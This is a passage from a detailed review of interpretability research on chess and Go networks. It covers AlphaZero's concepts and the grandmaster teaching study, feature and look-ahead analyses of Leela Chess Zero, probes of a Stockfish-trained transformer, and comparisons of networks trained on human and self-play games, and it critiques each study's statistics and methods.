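where each error is the squared distance between the concept vector and the best reconstruction. Take a concept vector (0.6, 0.8) and allow one basis vector from each side. If the human games supply (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (0.6, 0), with an error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's games supply (0, 1), the error is 0.36. The score is 0.28, and the concept counts as novel. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

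The novelty filter removed another 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 24 would be left after the teaching test and 17 or 18 after both. The novelty filter is much easier to pass than the teaching test. Every candidate came from a position in AlphaZero's own games, which gave it an advantage, and a concept could pass even if human games expressed it almost as well.

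### A bishop that provokes a pawn

In one of the puzzles, White is about to play its ninth move and wants to develop a bishop. The natural move is to e3, a good central square, and the grandmaster who received the puzzle chose it. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5. Black can attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, which it could have reached in one move.

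White loses no time by moving the bishop twice, because Black has also used an extra move. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. That pawn is part of the shelter for Black's king, and it cannot move back.

In one continuation, the result depends on that pawn. Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves a knight, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop that captured it. White has given up a queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. The sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but it loses if the pawn is on h7.

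The line that AlphaZero's search rates best for both sides does not include the sacrifice and leaves White only slightly better. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" for more ordinary reasons. The pawn on h6 makes Black's desired counterattack less effective and gives White's advancing pawns a target.

Schut acknowledges that human players already know how to provoke a weakness with a bishop. She thinks the potentially new element is its connection with a queen sacrifice made for long-term advantage rather than an immediate attack. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to advance a pawn from in front of its own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". Schut and her coauthors admit that what these positions have in common may not be obvious, and they warn that their verbal descriptions may oversimplify the concept.

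They tried to clarify the concept with a graph that links one concept to another when the presence of the first helps predict the presence of the second. The concept has strong links to "space", the room a side has for its pieces, and to recapturing material, both of which fit the puzzles. But the full graph contains 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, or 29%, so a link on its own is not very informative.

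### Teaching the grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess. Kramnik and Gukesh have held the world title, and Hou has been women's world champion. The published scores are anonymous.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In phase 1 they chose a move in each position and wrote down their reasoning. In phase 2 they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines behind it. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

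The preprint reports the scores as percentages. The journal version gives the counts, which make the size of the experiment easier to see:

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal version lists the fourth grandmaster's phase 3 result as 7 of 15 puzzles, but the 6-percentage-point improvement printed beside it fits 7 of 16. The difference hardly affects the total.

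All four grandmasters improved, and together they found 11 more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson than before it. Five of the 11 came from one grandmaster, who had found none before the lesson. The other three went from 13 correct answers out of 40 to 19. If we treat every puzzle as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the overall improvement is about 3 to 39 percentage points. If we leave out the grandmaster who had found none, the interval is −6 to 36, which includes zero.

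When the results are broken down by concept, scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, about seven times the reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Given those counts, the net gain of 11 puzzles is spread most evenly if five concepts gain two puzzles, three gain one and two lose one. The usual formula then gives a standard error of 0.32, and any less even spread gives a larger one. With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the evidence would be much weaker than the published figure implies.

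The preprint's abstract says "we show that this is possible" about extracting such hidden knowledge and learning from it. The journal version still calls the gain per concept statistically significant, but it describes the human experiment as a proof of concept and says that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. The counts support calling the experiment a proof of concept.

### A concept that one grandmaster did not learn

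Schut gives an example of a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn. It involves accepting a small loss of material in return for space and active pieces. In a phase 1 puzzle, White is a pawn down. AlphaZero advances the pawns in front of its own king and slowly takes over that side of the board, rather than trying to win the pawn back. The grandmaster found the first move but not all of the ideas behind it, and after seeing AlphaZero's analysis said that it "seems convincing to me".

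In phase 3, AlphaZero again ignored the missing material and pushed a pawn, this time on the far left of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that keeps the extra material. In AlphaZero's assessment, the rook would be badly placed there, and White could keep pushing the pawn to break up Black's position.

Schut concludes that the grandmaster did not learn the concept, and suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. She attributes the disagreement to human players' tendency to put king safety ahead of space and activity. But the grandmaster considered the right move and rejected it because of a specific reply, which could equally be an error of calculation or of judgement about one rook.

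### Knowing an idea and making it work

The post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions the whole experiment on the grounds that the grandmasters may have missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well than it does, not because they lacked a concept. Strong players, it argues, often know an idea and notice it in a position but don't play the move because they miss something critical a few moves later. Weighing several ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them.

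The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well. Every grandmaster knows that a pawn move in front of the king can be a weakness. Working out that it rescues a queen sacrifice four moves later takes calculation, and AlphaZero had the help of tree search. The authors had set raw computing power aside as a source of superhuman play, but their test doesn't separate it from knowledge. Schut lists as a possible confounder that the grandmasters often named AlphaZero's move in their phase 3 comments and then chose another. She attributes this to overthinking and the pull of familiar strategies, but one would also expect it if they had the idea and their calculations didn't support it.

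The same observation shows how strict the scoring was. A player who understood the plan but preferred another good move got no credit, so the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned. They may also overstate it, because a player can choose AlphaZero's move for a different reason. The written comments give some evidence of the players' reasoning. In phase 3, the grandmaster who had missed the bishop move solved two of the four new puzzles for that concept, after solving none of four in phase 1. Schut says that the idea behind the move was also right in both cases.

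### New puzzles and no comparison group

The puzzles in phase 3 had to be new, or the grandmasters could have passed by remembering the answers. A higher score in phase 3 might therefore come from easier puzzles. The team assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents systematic bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one phase could still get easier puzzles by chance. If four of the eight puzzles for a concept are easy, there is a 24% chance that at least three of them end up in phase 3, and the same chance that at least three end up in phase 1. Over 13 concepts, much of this imbalance should cancel out, though perhaps not all of it.

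The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. No grandmaster took the second test without the lesson, or after studying unrelated positions instead. Schut states that the experiment had no baseline for improvement on a concept the players hadn't studied, so they may simply have learned to look for the kinds of move a chess engine would consider. The journal version describes a similar possibility, that the lesson primed them to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. By the end of phase 2, each grandmaster had seen 12 or 16 solutions, many surprising. A sensible player would conclude that the obvious move was probably wrong, and that alone could raise the score.

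Schut replies that these elite players work with engines all the time, so a dozen more examples should not have changed their general approach much. The journal version also argues that experienced players are harder to prime because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. This is reasonable, but knowing how engines play is different from knowing that a particular set of puzzles rewards engine-like moves, and even an expert could learn that within an hour.

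Schut also replies that learning to think more like an engine would still be a benefit, given how well engines play. That is true for anyone who wants to improve at chess, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters learned particular concepts from M − H. To show that, they would have to improve more on the concepts they studied than on others. The team had used this kind of control with the AlphaZero students, training some of them on random positions, and those students did improve somewhat.

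Other researchers could run the missing control without access to AlphaZero. The grandmasters' individual answers are confidential, but the journal version comes with all the puzzles from the experiment. A new group of strong players could study AlphaZero's solutions for one set of concepts and then take a test on another.

### New to people, or rare in their games

The novelty filter measures whether AlphaZero's games express a concept better than human games do, but human games are an incomplete record of human knowledge. A player may understand a plan but avoid it because it is risky or hard to carry out with the clock running, or because a simpler move is good enough against a human opponent. The authors point out that AlphaZero trains to play the best move, whereas people also play to exploit an opponent's limited skill, time or energy. An idea could be rare in human games for that reason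 alone.

The phase 1 scores are also evidence that some of the solutions were within human reach. Before any teaching, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles, and one of them found it in 6 out of 16, though they might have found some of those moves for other reasons. People had also learned from AlphaZero before. Schut cites a 2019 book whose authors studied its games by hand and described habits such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board.

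In response to the objection that their concepts are not really new, the authors argue that a concept can be novel if it ties known ideas to particular arrangements of pieces where people would not normally apply them. They note that almost any complex chess idea is related to a broad and familiar one, such as sacrificing material, and that any description in words will make it sound familiar because the words already have meanings. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from humans mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant in a given position. For example, it puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

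This account is plausible, and the grandmasters' comments support it. One of them called the ideas "something new". But if the account is right, AlphaZero and its human students have the same ideas and differ in when they use them. The concepts that survived the filters then look like extensions of human chess, with parts that a grandmaster can recognise. That fits the domain-structure hypothesis, but selecting for teachability would have favoured such concepts anyway. The filters may have removed concepts further from human chess, or those concepts may take a form that no single vector can capture.

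A more recent study suggests that a large part of a chess network may be further from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien". However, low accuracy for known concepts doesn't show whether people could learn these representations, as the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's.

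## Inside two chess transformers: Leela Chess Zero and a Stockfish-trained model

The deeper layers that Lomasov and colleagues call "alien" belong to a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Recent versions of Leela Chess Zero, the open successor to AlphaZero, use the same design. Anyone can download Leela's networks, so researchers can apply tools developed for language models to a system that learned chess without human games. Their findings about Leela's late layers give reason to doubt that chess transformers become alien with depth.

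### A board of 64 tokens

In the transformer versions of Leela, each of the 64 squares is a token with its own vector of activations. In each layer, attention copies information between squares, using several parallel units called heads, and then a second step transforms each square's vector separately. At the end, the network scores a move using only the vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

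Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that the new design made Leela over 100 Elo points stronger than a network of similar size with the older convolutional design. Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. The researchers argue that the design also makes a network easier to interpret, because an activation can be traced to a particular square. In a related network trained on human games, some features looked obscure until the team checked which squares they were active on.

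Some of this legibility therefore comes from human design rather than training. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of Leela in which each square starts with a code for the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. It is less surprising that such a network represents knight moves than that it represents threats.

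### Breaking every layer into features

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built sparse replacements for every layer of a Leela network called BT4. They used transcoders for the step that transforms each square separately. For attention, they used a similar tool that splits the heads into many simple ones, each of which carries a single number from some squares to another. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. There are two replacements for each of the 15 layers, or 491,520 features in total. The team trained the replacements on positions from human games on Lichess, without changing BT4.

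Three chess players, with Elo ratings of roughly 1000, 2000 and 2100, then scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, while BT4's individual neurons averaged only 2.05. The players also scored complexity, which was low, averaging 2.25 for transcoder features and 2.54 for attention features. The dictionary features were much more consistent than neurons, but the ratings don't establish how much chess understanding they uncovered, since a feature that only marks knights would be perfectly consistent. The study also has no scores for a randomised network, and Heap and colleagues found that randomised language models can look just as readable as trained ones.

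The rule checks are more informative. In chess, a researcher can write an exact rule for what a feature seems to detect and test it on many positions. Precision is the share of the feature's activations where the rule holds, and recall is the share of the cases covered by the rule where the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 squares and the rule holds on 67 of them, but holds on 670 squares overall. Precision is then 67% and recall 10%. These are some of the published results, with layers numbered from 0 to 14:

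| What the feature marks | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A check that wins a rook or queen | 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares a bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A square where the queen or a rook can give check | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
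| The square where the chosen move lands | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |

The rules fit simple features almost perfectly and tactical ones only roughly. Lin and colleagues suggest that low recall often means the rule is too coarse, because the network divides a human concept such as a mating threat among several narrower features. This is plausible, and it would make those features more specific than the human concept but not foreign to it. For some tactical features, however, about 30% of activations fall outside the rule, and the researchers attribute part of this to weak activations on irrelevant squares.

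The team published 21 features out of nearly half a million, chosen because they were interpretable, and could not interpret some of the others. The replacements also miss part of what the layers compute, since they are only guaranteed to explain more than 60% of the variance. It is therefore unknown how much of Leela can be interpreted. The usual automatic method can't provide an estimate because language models still struggle to describe chess features reliably. This also prevents a direct comparison between Leela's interpretability scores and those of language models.

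### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues used steering to trace how BT4 reached its decision in a position where White can checkmate in one move. White's queen captures a pawn on h7, and Black's king can't take the queen because a white bishop on d3 guards h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 that gives check and 26.1% for a different queen capture. Such mistakes are rare, as BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles even without search.

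The bishop guards h7, and three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from the bishop's square to h7. When the researchers cut these connections, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. When they subtracted twice the features' normal contribution, it fell to 0.7%, though such a strong intervention is less reliable evidence.

A black rook on f7 would defend h7 if a black knight on g7 weren't in the way. BT4 has a feature for squares that an enemy rook covers along its row, and it is correctly active on g7 but not on h7. The team copied the feature's activation to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn. The mating move's probability dropped to 9.3%, and several features for queen attacks on h7 switched off. Both interventions had the effect that a chess player would predict, so here the labels describe information that the network uses.

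The mistake has a less intuitive cause, a white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate. When the researchers removed the pawn, the mating move's probability jumped to 91.7%. They got almost the same result, 90.6%, by leaving the pawn in place and deleting only the g2 activation of a feature that marks White's own pawns.

Lin and colleagues attribute this error to the network overvaluing defence. The g2 pawn protects the white queen on h3, which in their account makes the position look stable, so the network gives too little weight to an immediate win. Their measurements support only part of this explanation. A feature for queen exchanges tends to be more active when the queen is protected, and deleting the pawn feature reduces the exchange feature's activity by 37%. But suppressing the exchange feature directly raised the probability of the mating move by less than 4 percentage points,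 compared with nearly 62 from deleting the pawn feature. Suppressing it also made the other queen capture slightly more likely, whereas deleting the pawn feature reduced that move's probability from 26.1% to 0.3%. The experiment identifies the pawn feature as a cause of the error, but most of how it leads to the wrong move is still unexplained.

### Looking ahead without search

Jenner and colleagues asked whether Leela's network looks ahead internally, as chess players do, when the external tree search is turned off. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White mates with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each player's turn as one. A network that looks ahead should contain information about h4 before it chooses the first move.

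The researchers tested this by running the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. They copied the activations of one square from the second run into the first. In layer 10, doing this to the third move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's square and the altered one, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

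They also found that the information travels through an attention head in layer 12, which often connects the third move's square to the square where the first move lands. This connection is one of about 1.5 million numbers in the network's attention. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting it to zero would reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. A simple probe on the activations identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights.

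From 900,000 puzzles, the study kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller network did not, so the evidence concerns difficult tactics rather than ordinary moves. It also followed only one line of play in each position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line, though this depends heavily on the position.

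These results go beyond the probe studies of AlphaZero because they concern how the network chooses moves as well as facts about the board. Leela learned look-ahead, which people can recognise and explain, without human games. This is evidence for the domain-structure hypothesis, but the network was trained on the results of tree searches by an earlier Leela network, and tree search is a look-ahead procedure designed by people. The network may have learned to look ahead as much because of this training target as because of chess itself.

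### When the late layers reject a solution

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found positions, which they call forgotten puzzles, where the correct move is Leela's top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. They identified the top choice after each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. Look-ahead still operates in these puzzles. Future moves affect the output through the same attention head, and a probe can identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves.

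To find out what changes in the late layers, the team measured which chess concepts each layer's preferred moves would improve. For every legal move, they computed the change in a Stockfish 8 score such as king safety, then averaged these changes, weighted by the layer's move probabilities. If a layer gives 60% probability to a move that raises king safety by 0.5 and 40% to one that lowers it by 0.25, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2. In Leela, early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king of the side to move and reduce the opponent's threats.

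Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. At layer 13, this raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, and in a separate set it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random pushes had much less effect. However, puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and attacks, so making any cautious network more aggressive should improve its score. In another set, the same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no correct answer to override. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles is good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but the remedy is less specific than the 71.7% figure implies.

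Leela's training search did not favor this caution in these positions. When the team ran the search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The researchers think such positions probably never came up in training, and that the network applied caution that works well in normal games. On puzzles that Leela does solve, the final layer helps the engine.

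Lin and colleagues also attribute the missed mate to excessive caution, but the move BT4 prefers there is a capture with check, which doesn't look cautious. The more important finding for legibility is that familiar chess terms describe much of how the late layers change Leela's choices, even if Stockfish's formulas only approximate what the network computes.

### Fading concepts in a Stockfish-trained network

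The network in Lomasov and colleagues' study comes from DeepMind and learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from self-play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion examples. They trained the transformer to predict these estimates from the position and a candidate move. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest. Its rating in fast games against people on Lichess is 2895.

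This network had more human influence than Leela. Its training positions came from games people played, and Stockfish's evaluation network had learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. If human data were the main thing that makes a network legible, we would not expect this one to be less legible than Leela.

Lomasov and colleagues looked for six concepts, including control of the centre, knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) and pawn advances on either wing. They took labelled positions from a published set of 1,500 and tried three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The best probes in the early layers reached accuracies of up to about 85%. Accuracies in layer 15 were 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%.

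They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions from strong Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. The authors report that the accuracy of probes fitted on standard chess fell by 10–20% on these positions, and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns rather than an understanding of the concepts.

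The published scores show a smaller effect, with drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the six concepts and three probes, and an average drop of 7.6. The probes may also account for part of the drop, because they can rely on arrangements of pieces that usually accompany a concept in standard chess but are rarer in Chess960. Probes fitted only on Chess960 also did poorly, but they had just 40 examples of each concept, and each example has 1,024 activations for the move alone.

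### Alien, used up or out of the probe's reach

The authors interpret the decline from layer to layer as a conflict between playing strength and human concepts, in which early layers represent chess as people do and later ones depart from this to win games. A simpler explanation is that the late layers no longer need to keep the concepts separate.

The network's only output is an estimate of the chance of winning after one candidate move. Suppose it starts from 50% and adds 10 points for a knight outpost and 10 for an open file. A position with only the outpost and a position with only the open file both come to 60%. The network has used both concepts correctly, but we can't tell from the 60% which one was present. Ruoss and colleagues describe a network of 16 layers, so layer 15 is right next to the output, and we should expect much of this merging of concepts to have happened by then. Lomasov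 and colleagues count 18 layers, which would still put layer 15 near the end. AlphaZero's fading scores for material and imbalance may have a similar cause.

Two of the three probes also use only the activations for the last of the 79 input tokens, which represents the candidate move. A concept could disappear from that token's activations and still be readable from those of the tokens that describe the board.

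The third probe reads all the tokens, and its scores are lower still, which might seem to rule this out. But its formula is

S(R) = σ(v₂ · ReLU(Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂)

where R holds the activations of all tokens, v₁ has one weight per token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If v₁ puts all its weight on the move token and b₁ is large enough to keep every number positive, the formula reduces to logistic regression on the move token, which is exactly what one of the other probes does. The third probe could therefore have matched that probe's scores. On standard chess it did 12 to 17 percentage points worse, so its fitting must have failed to find a solution that was available. Low scores from this probe say little about whether the network holds a concept.

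The high scores in the early layers are also open to question. The move-token probes use the move that the network chose, and activations in early layers probably still reflect mainly which move it is. The move alone could reveal the concept, since a position labelled as an advance of the kingside pawns is likely to be one where a good player pushes one of those pawns. A probe could then succeed by recognising a pawn move, without any representation of the strategy behind it, and lose accuracy in later layers as the network converts the move into a winning chance. The transformer study reports neither of the baselines that McGrath and colleagues used to check for such shortcuts, the raw input and an untrained network.

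Leela provides some independent evidence about late layers. Lin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on a move are spread across the board in early layers and concentrated on the move's start and end squares in later ones. This fits an output that reads only those two squares, and it would make many facts about the rest of the board harder to find even if the network had not switched to an alien way of thinking. Some of the late features also have plain chess meanings, such as squares where the queen or a rook can give check. But the Stockfish-trained network's output differs from Leela's, so that network may not work the same way.

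Current evidence favors the simpler explanation for much of the fading, but it doesn't show that everything in the late layers is legible. To show that a network's reasoning had become alien, researchers would have to find activity that strongly affects its moves and that chess players can't understand even after studying it. The unreadable features in BT4 are obvious candidates, but Lin and colleagues did not measure how much of its play depends on them. For the Stockfish-trained network, a useful first step would be to remove a concept such as the knight outpost from an early layer and see whether the predicted winning chances change. If they do, the network uses the concept even though a probe at layer 15 can't detect it.

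## Experiments that change the training data: Go, chess, Othello and a video game

To isolate the effect of human data, an experiment should keep the game the same and change only the source of the training examples. Comparing a chess program with a chatbot cannot do this. No study has changed only the source, but several come close. None of them found that training on games played by people makes a network easier to interpret than training on other games does.

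### Two Go networks and one set of words

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) compared two networks that play Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones on a 19-by-19 grid. One network learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 human games. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned by self-play. ELF OpenGo is an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero.

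Tomlin's team took its labels for human concepts from comments on the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer project that ran until 2016, in which stronger players reviewed weaker players' games move by move. The team used 458,182 comments from 9,524 games and picked out the 30 most common Go terms. Each probe used a layer's activations for a position to predict whether the comment on that position contained a given term. This method can test for concepts that are very hard to define in code, such as "influence", the long-range effect of stones. The labels are noisy, however, because reviewers mention things that never happened in the game and leave out things that both players can see.

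Each probe's score is its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the probe gives a higher number to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random position whose comment doesn't. Suppose a probe for "atari" gives 0.8 and 0.4 to two positions whose comments contain the word, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three whose comments don't. The probe ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1, however rare the word is.

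The team ran the same probes on 60 control words, since some words might be predictable for reasons unrelated to Go. Half were the most common words in the comments, such as "the" and "white", and half were about as frequent as the Go terms, such as "hope" and "exchange". Go terms were clearly easier to predict. One control word, "opponents", still reached 0.85 in the imitation network and 0.89 in the self-play network, probably because it tends to accompany particular Go concepts. The team also probed a copy of the imitation network with random weights, which did significantly worse on the Go terms than the trained network. They reported no such baseline for the self-play network.

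These are the scores for some of the terms:

| Go term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | An attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | The opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | A repeating sequence of captures | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Reading | Calculating a sequence ahead | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Eye | An empty space that stones surround | 0.67 | 0.73 |
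| Overplay | An overly aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Sente | The initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Average of all 30 terms | | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The self-play network scored higher on 24 of the 30 terms, lower on 2, and the same on 4. The two networks' scores correlate at 0.97, so a term that was easy to predict from one network was nearly always easy to predict from the other. In both networks, the Go terms were easiest to predict from later layers. Simple patterns that the team detected with code, such as four stones in a row, were easiest to predict from early layers.

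The imitation network came out slightly behind, even though the test favored it by using positions from human games, the kind it had trained on. If a Go network got its human concepts from human games, the imitation network should have come out well ahead.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, though, because some words are easier to predict than others whatever the network. A reviewer who writes "fuseki" is talking about the opening, so a probe can do well just by detecting that the board is nearly empty. Such differences between words raise or lower both networks' scores together. The study doesn't report how strongly the untrained network's scores correlate with those of the trained ones, which would be useful to know. The small gap between the averages is better evidence, because it reflects how well the probes did rather than which words were hard.

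### What else differed between the Go networks

ELF OpenGo is a much stronger player than the imitation network, which reached a rating of about 1900 Elo on an online Go server. ELF OpenGo's developers report more than 5000, but on a scale that exaggerates differences. The networks also differ in architecture and input. The imitation network's input includes each group's liberties, the empty points next to it that save it from capture, while ELF OpenGo's includes some of the preceding positions instead.

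Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the inputs may explain the gaps for "ko", "eye" and "atari" (a threat to capture on the next move). But leaving out those three terms shrinks the self-play network's average lead only from 0.022 to 0.019. The earlier positions could help with other terms too, since a comment often concerns the move just played.

The difference in strength is the most serious problem because it could hide a real effect of human data. If stronger networks are more legible, and training on human games also makes a network more legible, the first effect would favor ELF OpenGo and the second would favor the imitation network, so the two might roughly cancel. The results for ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, hint that strength matters. The imitation network often misplayed ladders, and the probe for them also did worse on that network than on ELF OpenGo.

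The study therefore shows that a Go network can encode much of what commentators talk about without training on human games. It doesn't rule out that human games would help if the two networks played equally well. It also doesn't test the effect of training on human text, since neither network trained on any and the commentators' words served only as labels for the probes.

### Human-like moves and human concepts

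McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a chess network of AlphaZero's type on human games. They used the architecture of Leela Chess Zero but replaced the self-play games with games from Lichess. The resulting network, Maia, predicts the move a person would play rather than the best move. It has nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating range.

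The best version of Maia correctly predicted 52.9% of the moves made by players at about its own level. The highest figures for Leela and Stockfish were 46.0% and 41.1%. Training on human games therefore makes a network's moves more human. But Leela, which trained without human games, also made more human moves as it improved. An early version, close to random play, matched at most 26.3% of human moves, and each stronger version the paper lists did better.

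Chess players' impressions of style don't settle how human these programs are. According to McIlroy-Young and colleagues, many commentators found AlphaZero's style more human than that of earlier engines. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which had Leela and Maia play as a team, notes that others have called Leela's style "alien".

Two studies of Maia-2, Maia's successor, give reason to doubt that a network that plays like a person has more human concepts inside it. Maia-2 is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, so researchers can make it imitate a beginner or an expert without changing its weights. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, probed it with probes modelled on those of the AlphaZero study. As they raised the rating, Stockfish's overall evaluation became easier to read from the later activations. Two simpler concepts, the bishop pair and the chance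 to capture the enemy queen, stayed about as easy to read.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 172 concepts that a program can compute from the board, such as threats to particular pieces. Probe accuracy averaged 96% and typically varied by about 0.6 percentage points between rating levels. The team then studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and plays the best move at high ones. In the lowest rating range, Maia-2 chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions.

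To test whether the activations at low ratings contained enough information to choose better moves, the researchers retrained only the network's output layer, separately for each concept. The share of best moves in the lowest range rose to 82.8%. The new output layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts, so they were not simply better at chess. Steering gave a smaller improvement. Strengthening features associated with the relevant concept raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

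The same weights can thus produce a beginner's moves or an expert's while encoding nearly the same concepts. This makes Leela's less human moves only weak evidence that its concepts are less human, and Maia's more human moves only weak evidence that it is easier to interpret. But all 172 concepts are facts about the current board, so the result may not hold for concepts that involve long-term plans.

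### The missing comparison of Maia and Leela

No published study appears to have run the same probes on both Maia and Leela. Hammersborg and Strümke probed Leela, and Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2, both following the AlphaZero study. But the two networks have different architectures, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Monroe and colleagues have trained two networks that would make a better pair to compare. They used their Chessformer design for Maia-3, which predicts human moves, and for a Leela network that learned from a stored set of self-play games. Both networks learned from finished games by predicting moves and results, so the source of the games is one of the main differences between them. The Leela network is also larger, with 191 million weights compared with Maia-3's 79 million.

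The team ran its feature analysis only on Maia-3. It published the first 20 features of each layer, in arbitrary order, instead of choosing the clearest ones, and many features marked tactics such as forks and pins. Lin and colleagues found tactical features in Leela with similar tools, but they chose examples that were interpretable, so we can't tell from these two samples which network has more interpretable features.

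A proper comparison would also need to match the networks' playing strength. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed the output of each of Maia-3's attention heads in turn and measured how much this changed the score of a move. At a rating setting of 2500, the heads that mattered for knight forks were on average 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network than at 700. A difference between Maia and Leela at a particular layer could therefore come from their playing strength rather than their training data.

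### Othello: expert games and random ones

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) changed the training data but kept the architecture and the input the same. They used Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Their network, Othello-GPT, has the design of a small language model. It receives a list of the squares played so far and predicts the next one, as a language model predicts the next word.

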